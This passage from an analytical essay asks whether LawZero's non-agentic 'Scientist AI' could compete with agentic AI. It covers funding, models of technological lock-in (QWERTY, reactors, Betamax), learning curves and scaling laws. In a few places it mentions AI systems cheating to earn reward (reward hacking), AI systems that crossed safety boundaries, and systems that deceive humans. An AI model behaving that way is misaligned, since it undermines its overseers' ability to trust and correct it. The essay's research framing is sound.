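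The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points of probability. It was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

So two products of the dominant design come close to one of LawZero's goals without its training, which raises the standard a Scientist AI has to beat. But consistency is only part of the goal. The two best models still missed the true log-odds by 0.34 and 0.38 on average, and the test doesn't examine whether a model has goals. It is also small, with 90 items in the main comparison. In LawZero's favour, larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. Some of that is automatic, because two conflicting answers can't both be right, but it suggests that training against inconsistency could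 improve accuracy.

### Thirty million dollars, then three hundred

TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts LawZero's launch funding at $30 million. Be Giant, a Canadian outlet, gives $40 million without naming the currency. US$30 million was worth about C$41 million in June 2025, so both figures probably refer to the same funding. OpenAI announced a US$40 billion funding round in March 2025, more than 1,300 times LawZero's US$30 million.

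In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million more (LawZero, 2026). Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that Canada will contribute C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing centre in Canada. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$216 million, which would bring LawZero's known total to about US$246 million. OpenAI's single round is still over 160 times as large. Canada also plans to invest more in a language model developer than in LawZero, with a stake of up to $1.6 billion in the Canadian company Cohere (Gowling WLG, 2026).

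LawZero received its new money partly for reasons unrelated to performance. Its announcement cites recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries, and the ministers it quotes talk about jobs and national control over technology. Such reasons make the funding useful for a comparison, but they don't make it random. Bengio is the world's most cited living scientist, and the German minister praised the method itself. If LawZero does well, outsiders won't know how much of its success came from the design and how much from an exceptional team.

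### The funding trap

TRT World quotes Bengio as saying at the launch that the aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories would pay for training at frontier scale. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore needs evidence to raise frontier-scale funding, but the most convincing evidence would come from a system trained with that much funding.

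A calculation with invented numbers shows why a cheap demonstration may not be enough. A funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Scientist AI would match agents at frontier scale. A small pilot can easily mislead, because many ideas work at small scale and then fade, while some good ones need scale before they work at all. By Bayes' rule, the funder's estimate changes as follows:

| Pilot | Chance of success if the design is competitive | Chance of success if it is not | Funder's estimate after success | Funder's estimate after failure |
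|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Large | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

If the funder requires a 30 per cent chance before spending billions, only the large pilot can change the decision, because even a successful small pilot wouldn't raise the estimate enough. Somebody has to pay for the large pilot while the estimate is still 10 per cent.

Which design does better can also change with scale. On the two invented lines from earlier, the non-agentic design leads by almost 8 points when each design gets $30 million and by about 1 point when each gets $246 million, but it falls behind at frontier scale. If the non-agentic design had the steeper line instead, it could do worse in every test LawZero can afford and still be the better design at frontier scale.

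Late in 2026, Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals that could have an impact earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). It now wants to show that a different kind of training avoids reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward. Such a result may be cheaper to get and more likely to persuade a laboratory that already builds agents. But it would be evidence about honesty, and would do little to show whether non-agents can do the agents' work.

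### Borrowing the rival's model

LawZero can save a lot of money by starting from open-weight models, which companies publish for anyone to download and modify. TRT World reports that LawZero planned to use open-source models in training. But as with Kimi-Dev, LawZero's spending would then exclude what other companies had paid for the model and its data, which may include records of agents at work.

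The July 2026 paper specifies a Predictor that doesn't start from a pretrained LLM. This matters for the theorem because R describes a population of untrained networks. If training started from an LLM that had learned human goals from text, dangerous Predictors might no longer be rare at the start. LawZero can afford a stronger system if it starts from a pretrained LLM, but the safety argument would then support that system much less.

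| Result at small scale | Built on an open-weight LLM | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The method may have helped, or the LLM may already have had the ability | Good evidence for the design at that size, but not at frontier scale |
| Failure | The method may be weak, or may clash with the LLM's earlier training | The design may be weak, or the system may be too small |

A control would make the left-hand column much more informative. Researchers could take two copies of one open-weight LLM and train both on the same underlying sources with the same amount of compute, using LawZero's objective for one and standard methods for the other. The difference between the two trained models would show what the objective adds to that LLM. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pretrained LLM to gather evidence about the relative safety and accuracy of their approach. Running this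 experiment with a control would be a sensible first use of the new money.

### Spending that teaches the funder something

Giving all the money to LawZero makes the result depend on one team. Splitting it among independent teams would help, but each would have less. If projects with the same design and budget typically differ by 5 points because of skill and luck, a funder would need about 16 projects per design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between designs. Dividing US$216 million among 32 projects leaves less than US$7 million each, enough to fine-tune existing models but far too little for frontier-scale training. A funder could run many small projects first and then a few large ones.

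Funders should also fix the targets before work starts, as Santos did in the tax experiment. For a Scientist AI, these might include giving accurate probabilities for events after its training data ends, or catching a set share of harmful actions without blocking too many harmless ones. It would be compared with a standard model given the same computing power. A funder could promise in advance to pay for the next, larger stage if the system passes. LawZero would then know what evidence is enough, and neither side could choose a flattering test afterwards, though the pilot itself would be no more reliable.

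How the funder picks the teams also matters. If a panel funds its favourites, the winners will probably be better than the losers even without the money. A lottery avoids this because the panel only rejects proposals that aren't good enough, and the winners are drawn at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way. With a separate draw for each design, comparing winners and losers would show what the money achieved, and comparing winners across designs would show how the designs perform at the same grant size. The second comparison could still mislead if better teams had applied to work on agents.

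Officials who dislike lotteries can learn something similar from an ordinary ranking. The economist Sabrina Howell (2017) did this in *Financing Innovation*, a study of the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards the budget would cover. They therefore couldn't push a favourite just over the line. The last winner and the first loser should be similar firms, so a sudden difference in their later success is probably due to the grant. In simplified form, Howell estimated

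outcome = effect of the grant + smooth effect of rank + effect of the competition + chance

The rank term allows for better firms ranking higher, and the competition term allows some fields or years to be easier than others.

A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, and also increased its patenting and revenue. The second-stage grants, of about $1 million, had little effect on a firm's chance of getting venture capital. Howell concludes that the first grants helped by paying for prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty, and that official approval was probably not the reason.

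This is encouraging for Bengio's plan, since it shows that a small public grant can produce evidence that attracts much larger private investment. But an energy prototype may be more convincing than a small AI model if it uses the same physical process as the final product. Howell also measured the effect of grants on firms and did not compare rival technologies.

The method needs many competitions with winners and losers close to the funding cutoff, but Canada and Germany announced one large award and no runner-up. It also measures the effect of funding only on projects near the cutoff, which may differ from the effect on the best projects. With only a few dozen Scientist AI proposals, a funder would probably learn more from a lottery, because every proposal in the draw could be included in the comparison.

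## Reactors and keyboards: judging technologies that lost

Nobody has built a Scientist AI at frontier scale, so its supporters and critics are both guessing how good it would be. Some older industries also chose between rival designs, and economists have argued for decades about whether the losing designs were worse or just unlucky. They have learned much more about why certain designs won than about how good the others could have become.

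### How luck can pick a winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of such contests. He circulated it as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and published it six years later as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter chooses when their old machine wears out, takes whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment, and keeps it. Each adoption improves the technology a little, which raises the return for the next adopter.

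Adopters come in two equally common types. R-types lean towards A and S-types towards B, and they arrive in random order. Arthur's payoff table uses letters. With invented numbers, and with n(A) and n(B) for the number of earlier adopters of each technology, it might look like this:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 12 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |
| S-type | 5 + n(A) | 11 + n(B) |

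B is the better technology for this market as a whole. Averaged over the two types, B starts at 10.5 and A at 8.5, and both improve at the same rate.

Let d be A's lead, n(A) − n(B). If ties go to the leader, an R-type chooses A until B is 2 adoptions ahead, and an S-type chooses B until A is 6 ahead. Between those limits, d rises by one whenever an R-type arrives and falls by one whenever an S-type does, like a running score of coin tosses. Once d reaches either limit, both types choose the leader, and since each new adoption extends the lead, the other technology never gets another customer.

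Because the tosses are fair, the expected value of d stays at zero until the contest ends. If p is A's chance of winning, then

6p − 2(1 − p) = 0

so p is 1/4. The inferior technology takes the whole market one time in four, although every adopter chose sensibly. On average the contest is over after only 12 adoptions. An observer who knew every number in the table still couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order of arrival.

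Reversing the result quickly becomes expensive. When A is 6 adoptions ahead, a tiny subsidy would bring the next S-type back to B. Fifty adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 50 points.

Suppose A gets a head start because a large buyer with unusual needs buys four units before anyone else arrives. The expected value of d is now 4, so p is 3/4. Those four purchases have tripled A's chance of winning without making it any better suited to ordinary customers.

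They also make A's victory weaker evidence that A is better. An outsider might know that one technology is better by the margin in the table, but not which one. If neither had a head start, the better technology would win 75 per cent of the time. With four early purchases, A always wins if it is better and wins 75 per cent of the time if it is worse, so after a win for A, the chance that A is better is only 57 per cent. If B won, the outsider could be sure that B was better.

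Arthur's model depends on payoffs that keep rising with adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as adoption grows, because engineers use up the good dam sites. Arthur expects technologies of that kind to share the market in fairly predictable proportions. Two technologies can also coexist if their improvement levels off.

### What buyers and owners can foresee

Adopters in this model look only at today's payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think real buyers and sellers are less short-sighted. They examine another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. Two straight lines fit that description, where n is the number of earlier adopters of the same technology:

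A: 10 + 0.1n

B: 4 + 0.3n

The first adopter chooses A, and so does every later one. The hundred and first adopter gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the first hundred had chosen B.

Someone who owned B and knew these numbers could prevent this. With A still unused, the owner would have to pay the first adopter of B 6 points, the next 5.7, and so on down to nothing at the twenty-first. These subsidies total 63 points. After a hundred adoptions, B would be worth 24 points more to an adopter than an unused A, so the owner could recover the subsidies by charging three later adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that patents and other forms of ownership give somebody a reason to make this kind of investment.

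Their argument requires an owner who knows how B will improve. If nobody knows, they say, people may later regret choosing A, but the choice was not an avoidable error. The dispute about agents looks much more like this case. Gwern and Bengio disagree about how a well-funded non-agentic system would perform, and an investor has no table that shows how it would.

A head start can fail even when buyers do have the relevant facts, as it did in home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA introduced a recorder using the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. Betamax could by then record for two hours, but RCA's machine could record for four, long enough for a football game. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months. The larger VHS cassette also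 held more tape, allowing a better combination of picture quality and playing time, so picture quality was no reason to prefer Betamax.

People in the 1950s had no easy way to learn how a type of nuclear reactor would perform after engineers had built fifty of them, whereas a customer could learn a recorder's playing time from an advertisement.

### The navy's reactor

A power reactor needs a coolant to carry heat out of its core, and most designs also need a material that slows neutrons to sustain the reaction. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both jobs. Heavy-water reactors use water with a heavier form of hydrogen, and the main gas-cooled designs used carbon dioxide as the coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. In the 1950s all three were serious candidates for generating electricity.

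Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses this history to illustrate Arthur's theory. He reports that light water came to dominate even though experts considered it inferior to other technologies. He attributes its success largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it intensively to drive submarines. By the time the rival designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too well established to dislodge.

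Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how the team under Admiral Hyman Rickover adapted a warship reactor design to build the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The station was running less than four years after construction began. The United States was in a hurry because it was competing with the Soviet Union, and adapting the naval design was the fastest way to get a civilian plant. Commercial firms then developed the same type of reactor further.

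The navy needed a compact submarine reactor that would work for long periods at sea, and it could accept a high price for one. An electricity company has plenty of space and cares mainly about cost. The navy's support therefore resembles the four early purchases of A. It comes much closer than AI investment does to a change in spending unrelated to merit, which makes the case useful to a statistician.

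The separation isn't perfect, because both a submarine crew and a power company want a reactor that is reliable and easy to control. If the navy chose light water partly because engineers could make it work soon, its choice also reflected something that civilian customers valued. The bias is probably smaller than in AI, but it is hard to say by how much.

The history gives a convincing reason for light water's lead. Whether the wrong reactor won is a much harder question, because it depends on how far the others would have improved. Suppose light water's value to an electricity company was 20 after a hundred plants, while gas-cooled reactors had reached 6 after ten. These invented figures are compatible with very different futures for the gas-cooled design:

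| Assumed value of gas-cooled reactors after n plants | After 10 plants | After 100 plants | Better design after 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 0.1n | 6 | 15 | Light water, at 20 |
| 3 + 0.3n | 6 | 33 | Gas-cooled |

Earlier plants would help only slightly to distinguish the two lines. After five plants the lines are only 1 point apart, and an ordinary construction delay could easily hide that difference. The navy's intervention doesn't help either, because it added experience only with light water.

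Other countries supply some of the missing experience. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, and Canada built heavy-water ones and exported several. Both of these rivals to light water supplied electricity on a large scale. But Britain and Canada had different regulators, fuel policies and construction industries from the United States, and neither design got as many orders as light water. Differences in cost per unit of electricity would therefore reflect national circumstances and less experience with the rival designs, as well as the merits of the reactors.

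A better natural experiment would need several navies that had picked different reactors for their own reasons, in countries with otherwise similar power industries. With only one navy and one winning design, nobody can calculate how much the extra investment improved performance.

Like the navy, LawZero's donors want something different from what most customers want. But the navy's money put light-water reactors ahead of all other designs, while the donors' money leaves LawZero's non-agentic AI far behind agents.

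Engineers can also try to work out on paper what a losing design could have achieved. Arthur gives the example of cars, where petrol engines gained a decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded that a steam engine for a car could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But a paper analysis can't show how an engine would cope with manufacturing defects or cold mornings. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that steam was hopeless, but only weak evidence that it would have been better. Bengio's theorem about honest predictors has a similar limitation, since a proof can make a design more credible without showing how a working version will perform.

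### A keyboard that people could still test

A keyboard layout doesn't improve with use, so researchers can test a losing layout against the winner long after the contest is over. They need only typists and time to train them.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. In early typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters jammed if neighbouring bars moved in quick succession. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. QWERTY's lead was still slight at the start of the 1880s, when the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some competing typewriters had no bars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

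In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted by its inventors to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices owned. Manufacturers could change a machine's layout cheaply, but typists couldn't easily learn a new one. By about 1905, even makers of machines without type bars were offering QWERTY.

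David goes further and calls QWERTY the wrong system. His main evidence is a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining a group of typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

David explains that employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm. But if training costs were recovered in ten days, an employer would lose nothing as long as the typist stayed for two weeks. The larger the claimed advantage, the harder it is to explain why so few large offices tried to get it.

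Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. One fault in the navy's study was that it measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY group's average speed over the first four and last four days. A typist who improves by one word a minute each day for 20 days gains 19 words a minute by the first measure and only 16 by the second, so the difference in method alone would make Dvorak look better.

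A later test had better controls. *The Dvorak Keyboard* recounts that the US General Services Administration, which buys office equipment for the government, commissioned Earle Strong to check the navy's result. Strong's 1956 study found that QWERTY was at least as efficient. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* adds that research up to the 1970s found little or no advantage for Dvorak. Some typing researchers have still called Dvorak more efficient, although their estimates of the benefit vary.

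A large advantage for Dvorak seems unlikely, though a small one remains possible. David could still be right about why QWERTY won. Early events may well have led to its adoption over other layouts that were about as good, in which case adopting it by accident did little harm.

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) tested for lock-in in a controlled experiment. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two competing platforms, and what each person earned depended partly on who else had chosen the same one. The inferior platform was available first, but the groups moved to the better one when it appeared. This is good evidence that a head start and the benefit of choosing what others choose don't always lock people in. But the groups were small, the volunteers could work out which platform paid more, and no one had years of typing practice to lose. The experiment tested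 whether people can move together to an option they know is better, whereas investors choosing between AI designs first have to find out which design is better.

### Neural networks and the machines they needed

Arthur's technologies improve as people adopt them, but a design can also gain or lose because of equipment built for another purpose. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is the deep neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models.

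Researchers had most of the algorithms needed for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. According to Hooker, backpropagation, the usual method for training these networks, dates to 1963 and was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. But the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a computer can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. But ordinary processors worked through instructions largely in sequence and lost time moving data to and from memory.

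The favoured approach of that period, symbolic AI, relied on facts and logical rules written by people. It ran well on existing computers and suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog. Hooker thinks this fit contributed to its long success. Someone comparing results in 1985 would have seen symbolic programs doing useful work and neural networks struggling, and could easily have concluded that neural networks were a bad idea.

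Graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at the calculations that neural networks need. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Also in 2012, a university team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Each of their networks trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards, which almost any laboratory could afford. Their entry, which averaged several networks, left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images. The runner-up, which used a well-established approach, did so for 26.2 per cent.

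This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a neglected AI design without spending billions. If a Scientist AI had an advantage that large, LawZero's first $30 million should be more than enough to reveal it on some task. Supporters of agents could reasonably ask why such a promising idea would need frontier-scale funding before it could outperform agents on any task.

The low price is misleading, however, because it leaves out what other people had already paid for. Gamers had financed the graphics processors, and another research team had collected and labelled the photographs. In 1990 the same three researchers could not have bought the equipment at any price a university would pay. The networks could win cheaply only once the processors and photographs existed, so their poor results before then were weak evidence of how good they were.

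It is also unclear how often neglected designs recover. Neural networks are famous because they recovered, while most ideas that never did are forgotten, and some of those may have been good. If a sound design had a one-in-five chance of a cheap breakthrough in any decade, it would go thirty years without one about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). A long record of failure should therefore lower a funder's estimate that a design is sound, but not by much.

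Specialised hardware may have made the wait longer for unusual designs. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a proposed improvement on standard image-recognition networks, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for the standard ones. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so a small project can't build its own to find out whether the idea or the hardware is at fault. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different machines.

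Hardware is probably not the main obstacle for a Scientist AI. Its Predictor and Explainer are neural networks and can run on the same chips as an agent. It could even suit those chips well, since they can compute many of the probability estimates it needs for one answer at the same time, while an agent often has to wait for a tool to finish before taking another step. The lack of ready-made software is a bigger disadvantage. The closest parallel to the missing graphics processor may be training data that separates claims from facts. LawZero can't count on someone else having already made the dataset it needs, as the ImageNet winners could.

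## Extrapolating learning curves and scaling curves

An analyst could try to use the costs of the first few gas-cooled reactors to estimate what the hundredth would have cost. If further experience kept lowering costs at the same rate as the builders' early experience did, a formula would give the hundredth reactor's cost.

The same method seems to offer an easy way to compare agentic and non-agentic AI. Someone would fit a curve to how each design improved as investment in it grew, then compare the two curves at the same level of investment. This would also give an idea of how good the losing technology could become, which adopters in Arthur's model of lock-in lack.

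### Wright's law

The usual formula comes from Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production. In 1936 he conjectured that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built:

cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Wright's aeroplanes became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, so b was about 0.32.

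Suppose that, after x units of experience, agentic design A does a job for 100 · x^(−0.2) dollars and non-agentic design N does it for 150 · x^(−0.3) dollars. A has 1,000 units of experience and N has 10, so today A costs $25 per job and N costs $75. With 1,000 units, N would cost $19 per job according to its formula. A funder who trusted both curves would conclude that the world had invested in the wrong design.

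### Nordhaus's objection

Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to experience making the product. Materials get cheaper, and engineers borrow ideas from other industries. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warns about using learning curves in climate and energy models. He argues that a simple fit counts outside progress as learning.

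Let outside progress lower the cost by h a year, and let cumulative output grow by y a year. Learning then lowers the cost by a further b · y, so

annual fall in cost = h + b · y

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output, and ignores everything else, divides this fall by y:

fitted exponent = b + h/y

Falling prices also raise demand, so y depends on h. Say that price equals cost, that demand would grow by d a year at constant prices, and that each 1 per cent fall in price raises demand by e per cent. With steady growth, output and cumulative output grow at the same rate, and

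y = d + e · (h + b · y) = (d + e · h) / (1 − e · b)

If the true exponent is 0.1, outside progress is 2 per cent a year, demand growth is 4 per cent and the elasticity, e, is 1, then output growth, y, is 6 / 0.9, or 6.7 per cent a year. The fitted exponent is 0.1 + 2/6.7, or 0.4. The analyst therefore expects each doubling of output to lower the cost by 24 per cent, when it actually lowers it by 7 per cent.

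The difference arises because outside progress lowers the cost over time. At 6.7 per cent growth, cumulative output takes about ten years to double, and outside progress alone lowers the cost by about 19 per cent in that time. A government that doubled cumulative output in one year would get the 7 per cent reduction but almost none of the reduction from outside progress.

A product can have a plausible learning curve even without any learning. If b is zero and the other numbers stay the same, y is 6 per cent and the fitted exponent is one third. That implies a saving of 21 per cent per doubling, almost exactly Wright's figure for aeroplanes. Wright may well have been correct about aeroplanes, but a good fit and a familiar slope are poor evidence that experience caused the savings.

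When two designs are compared, this error favours the one that has grown more slowly, because the error grows as y shrinks. In the example with A and N, suppose both have a true exponent of 0.1 and both benefit from outside progress of 2 per cent a year, such as cheaper chips. If A's experience grew by 20 per cent a year and N's by 10 per cent, their fitted exponents would be 0.2 and 0.3, as above. N seems to learn faster only because it has had less investment. If a funder quickly bought N the missing experience, its cost would fall from $75 to about $47 instead of $19, and A would still be cheaper.

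When output grows steadily, adding calendar time to the regression doesn't separate outside progress from the effect of cumulative output, because the logarithm of cumulative output is also a straight line in time. Ordinary ups and downs in production barely help, since a running total smooths them out. At 6.7 per cent growth the total is about 15 times one year's output, so a year with output 20 per cent above trend raises the total by only 1.3 per cent. To separate the two effects, an economist needs a product whose output rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to its price.

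### Tanks, ships and armoured cars

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that American munitions orders in the Second World War depended on the needs of the battlefield and hardly at all on price. In 1940 officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that “the criterion is not low costs but victory”.

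Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling, roughly in line with the cumulative number built. If the savings had come from high-volume production, they should have disappeared when volume dropped.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first contains monthly labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, partly from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, many of them from a formerly secret handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten indices of contract prices. Because some factories had made similar goods before the war, the team also estimated each product's earlier experience. American industry had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000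 during it, so the team credited each aircraft model with initial experience equal to a fifth of its wartime production.

They then related changes in the logarithm of cost to changes in the logarithm of experience, with a constant for outside progress.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost, % | Exponent, ignoring outside progress | Exponent, allowing for it | Experience's share of the fall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
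| Labour per unit | 6.6 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67 |
| Unit costs | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40 |
| Contract prices | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 46 |

In the labour data, experience grew by about 20 per cent a month. Multiplying this by the exponent of 0.22 gives 4.4 percentage points, so experience accounts for two thirds of the 6.6 per cent monthly fall. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), summarises the result as “roughly similar proportions” for experience and outside progress.

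Learning is real, and Nordhaus was right to question its estimated size. In the last two rows, ignoring outside progress makes the exponent nearly 80 per cent too large. The wartime estimates also vary much less than Nordhaus's. Lafond and colleagues report that adding a time trend to the data he studied could change an exponent more than tenfold, because production in those data had mostly grown at a steady rate.

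The result for contract prices is the weakest of the three. Lafond and colleagues left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose. When they allowed each remaining branch its own rate of progress unrelated to experience, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. Officials also used Wright's law when negotiating aircraft contracts, so some prices may have fallen with experience partly because both sides expected them to. Later renegotiation based on actual costs would have limited this effect.

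A harder problem is that "outside progress" may include the effects of investment. In the labour data it amounts to about 2.2 per cent a month, or over 20 per cent a year, which is far too fast for ordinary technical progress. Factories were adding machinery throughout the war, and an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships attributed most of the gain in labour productivity to the extra equipment. In a comparison of AI designs, new equipment is part of the investment, so an analyst who counted its effect as outside progress would underestimate what spending achieves.

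Product-level learning may not have made industry as a whole more efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, fell by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941. This is compatible with product-level learning if firms moved from goods they made well to unfamiliar ones and then gradually improved. If something similar happens in AI, engineers who move from agents to a Scientist AI will get better at the new work, but the field as a whole may get less from them at first.

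Wartime factories also made large numbers of nearly identical products, whereas an AI laboratory trains a few models and changes the design each time. It isn't clear what x should count, and training runs, dollars and researchers' years would each give a different exponent.

### Scaling curves and the size of the experiment

AI researchers have one great advantage over economists, because they can set the investment themselves. They can train a small model and a large one in the same week, on the same data, so neither the passage of time nor customers' response to prices affects the slope. A scaling curve usually has the form

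error = E + k · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is error that no amount of computing removes, and k and α come from the fit. The curve predicts what more computing would do with today's methods. It leaves out the better methods that more research would bring, which may be most of what a neglected design lacks.

An early comparison showed that the ranking of model designs can change as the models get larger. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 language models with ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They included the standard Transformer, the network behind today's LLMs; the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search; and the Switch Transformer, a “mixture of experts” that uses only part of its network for each token. The scores below measure prediction error, so lower is better.

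| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Switch Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.01 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.66 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Extra large | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.62 |

The Evolved Transformer barely beats the standard Transformer at the smallest size, possibly by chance, and trails it at every other size, most clearly at the largest. The Switch Transformer leads at four sizes and comes last at the fifth. Models of the same nominal size didn't use the same amount of compute, and the largest Switch model used about a third less per pass than the largest Transformer. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled that Switch model badly and that it doesn't represent the design's potential.

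The 2022 study gave the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, one of the flattest slopes of its ten designs, 0.23 against 0.54 for the standard Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on later research to credit mixtures of experts with halving the computation needed for a given result. A funder who relied on the 2022 slope could have abandoned a good idea because of one poorly configured model.

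In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design that Melis's team had improved by tuning, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. At one level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. At a lower error, which took the LSTM about a hundred times as much computing to reach as the first, it needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

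With power-law exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the ratio of the computing the two models need grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computing. A hundredfold increase in C multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, close to the measured change from 7.9 to 29.

Extrapolating this to 2023 budgets and combining it with other advances gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. Earlier researchers had estimated 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of their total, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better division of computing between larger models and more data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale.

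The total is very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a budget roughly 100,000 times that of their own largest runs. That budget follows the general trend among notable models, and the top models of 2023 used far more. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the small-scale results, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The statistical error in each exponent was at most 0.001, but that covers only the scatter around the line, and they expect larger errors from tuning, from the data and from the assumed value of E. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so the older design may again have been treated less carefully.

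Nordhaus's problem also arises when researchers estimate progress from published models instead of running experiments. The computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so time and computing have increased together. An observer may think that algorithms are improving every year when an existing algorithm is only being used at larger scale. The estimate also depends on the baseline, since the same series of mixture-of-experts models shows efficiency improving by about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary Transformers. Someone who compares agents with a pipeline from 2024 could make the same mistake and see a growing benefit from agency when only budgets have grown.

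*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which a better algorithm improves an AI system only as long as there is enough training compute to use it. Under that assumption, a small laboratory could invent an excellent non-agentic method and see no benefit until somebody paid for a larger training run.

### Where two curves cross

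The Transformer outperformed the LSTM throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so small runs identified the better design even though they understated its lead. It is harder to identify the better design when one starts behind but improves faster.

Let C be investment in millions of dollars, and suppose the two designs have these errors:

Agentic: 0.8 · C^(−0.10)

Non-agentic: 1.0 · C^(−0.14)

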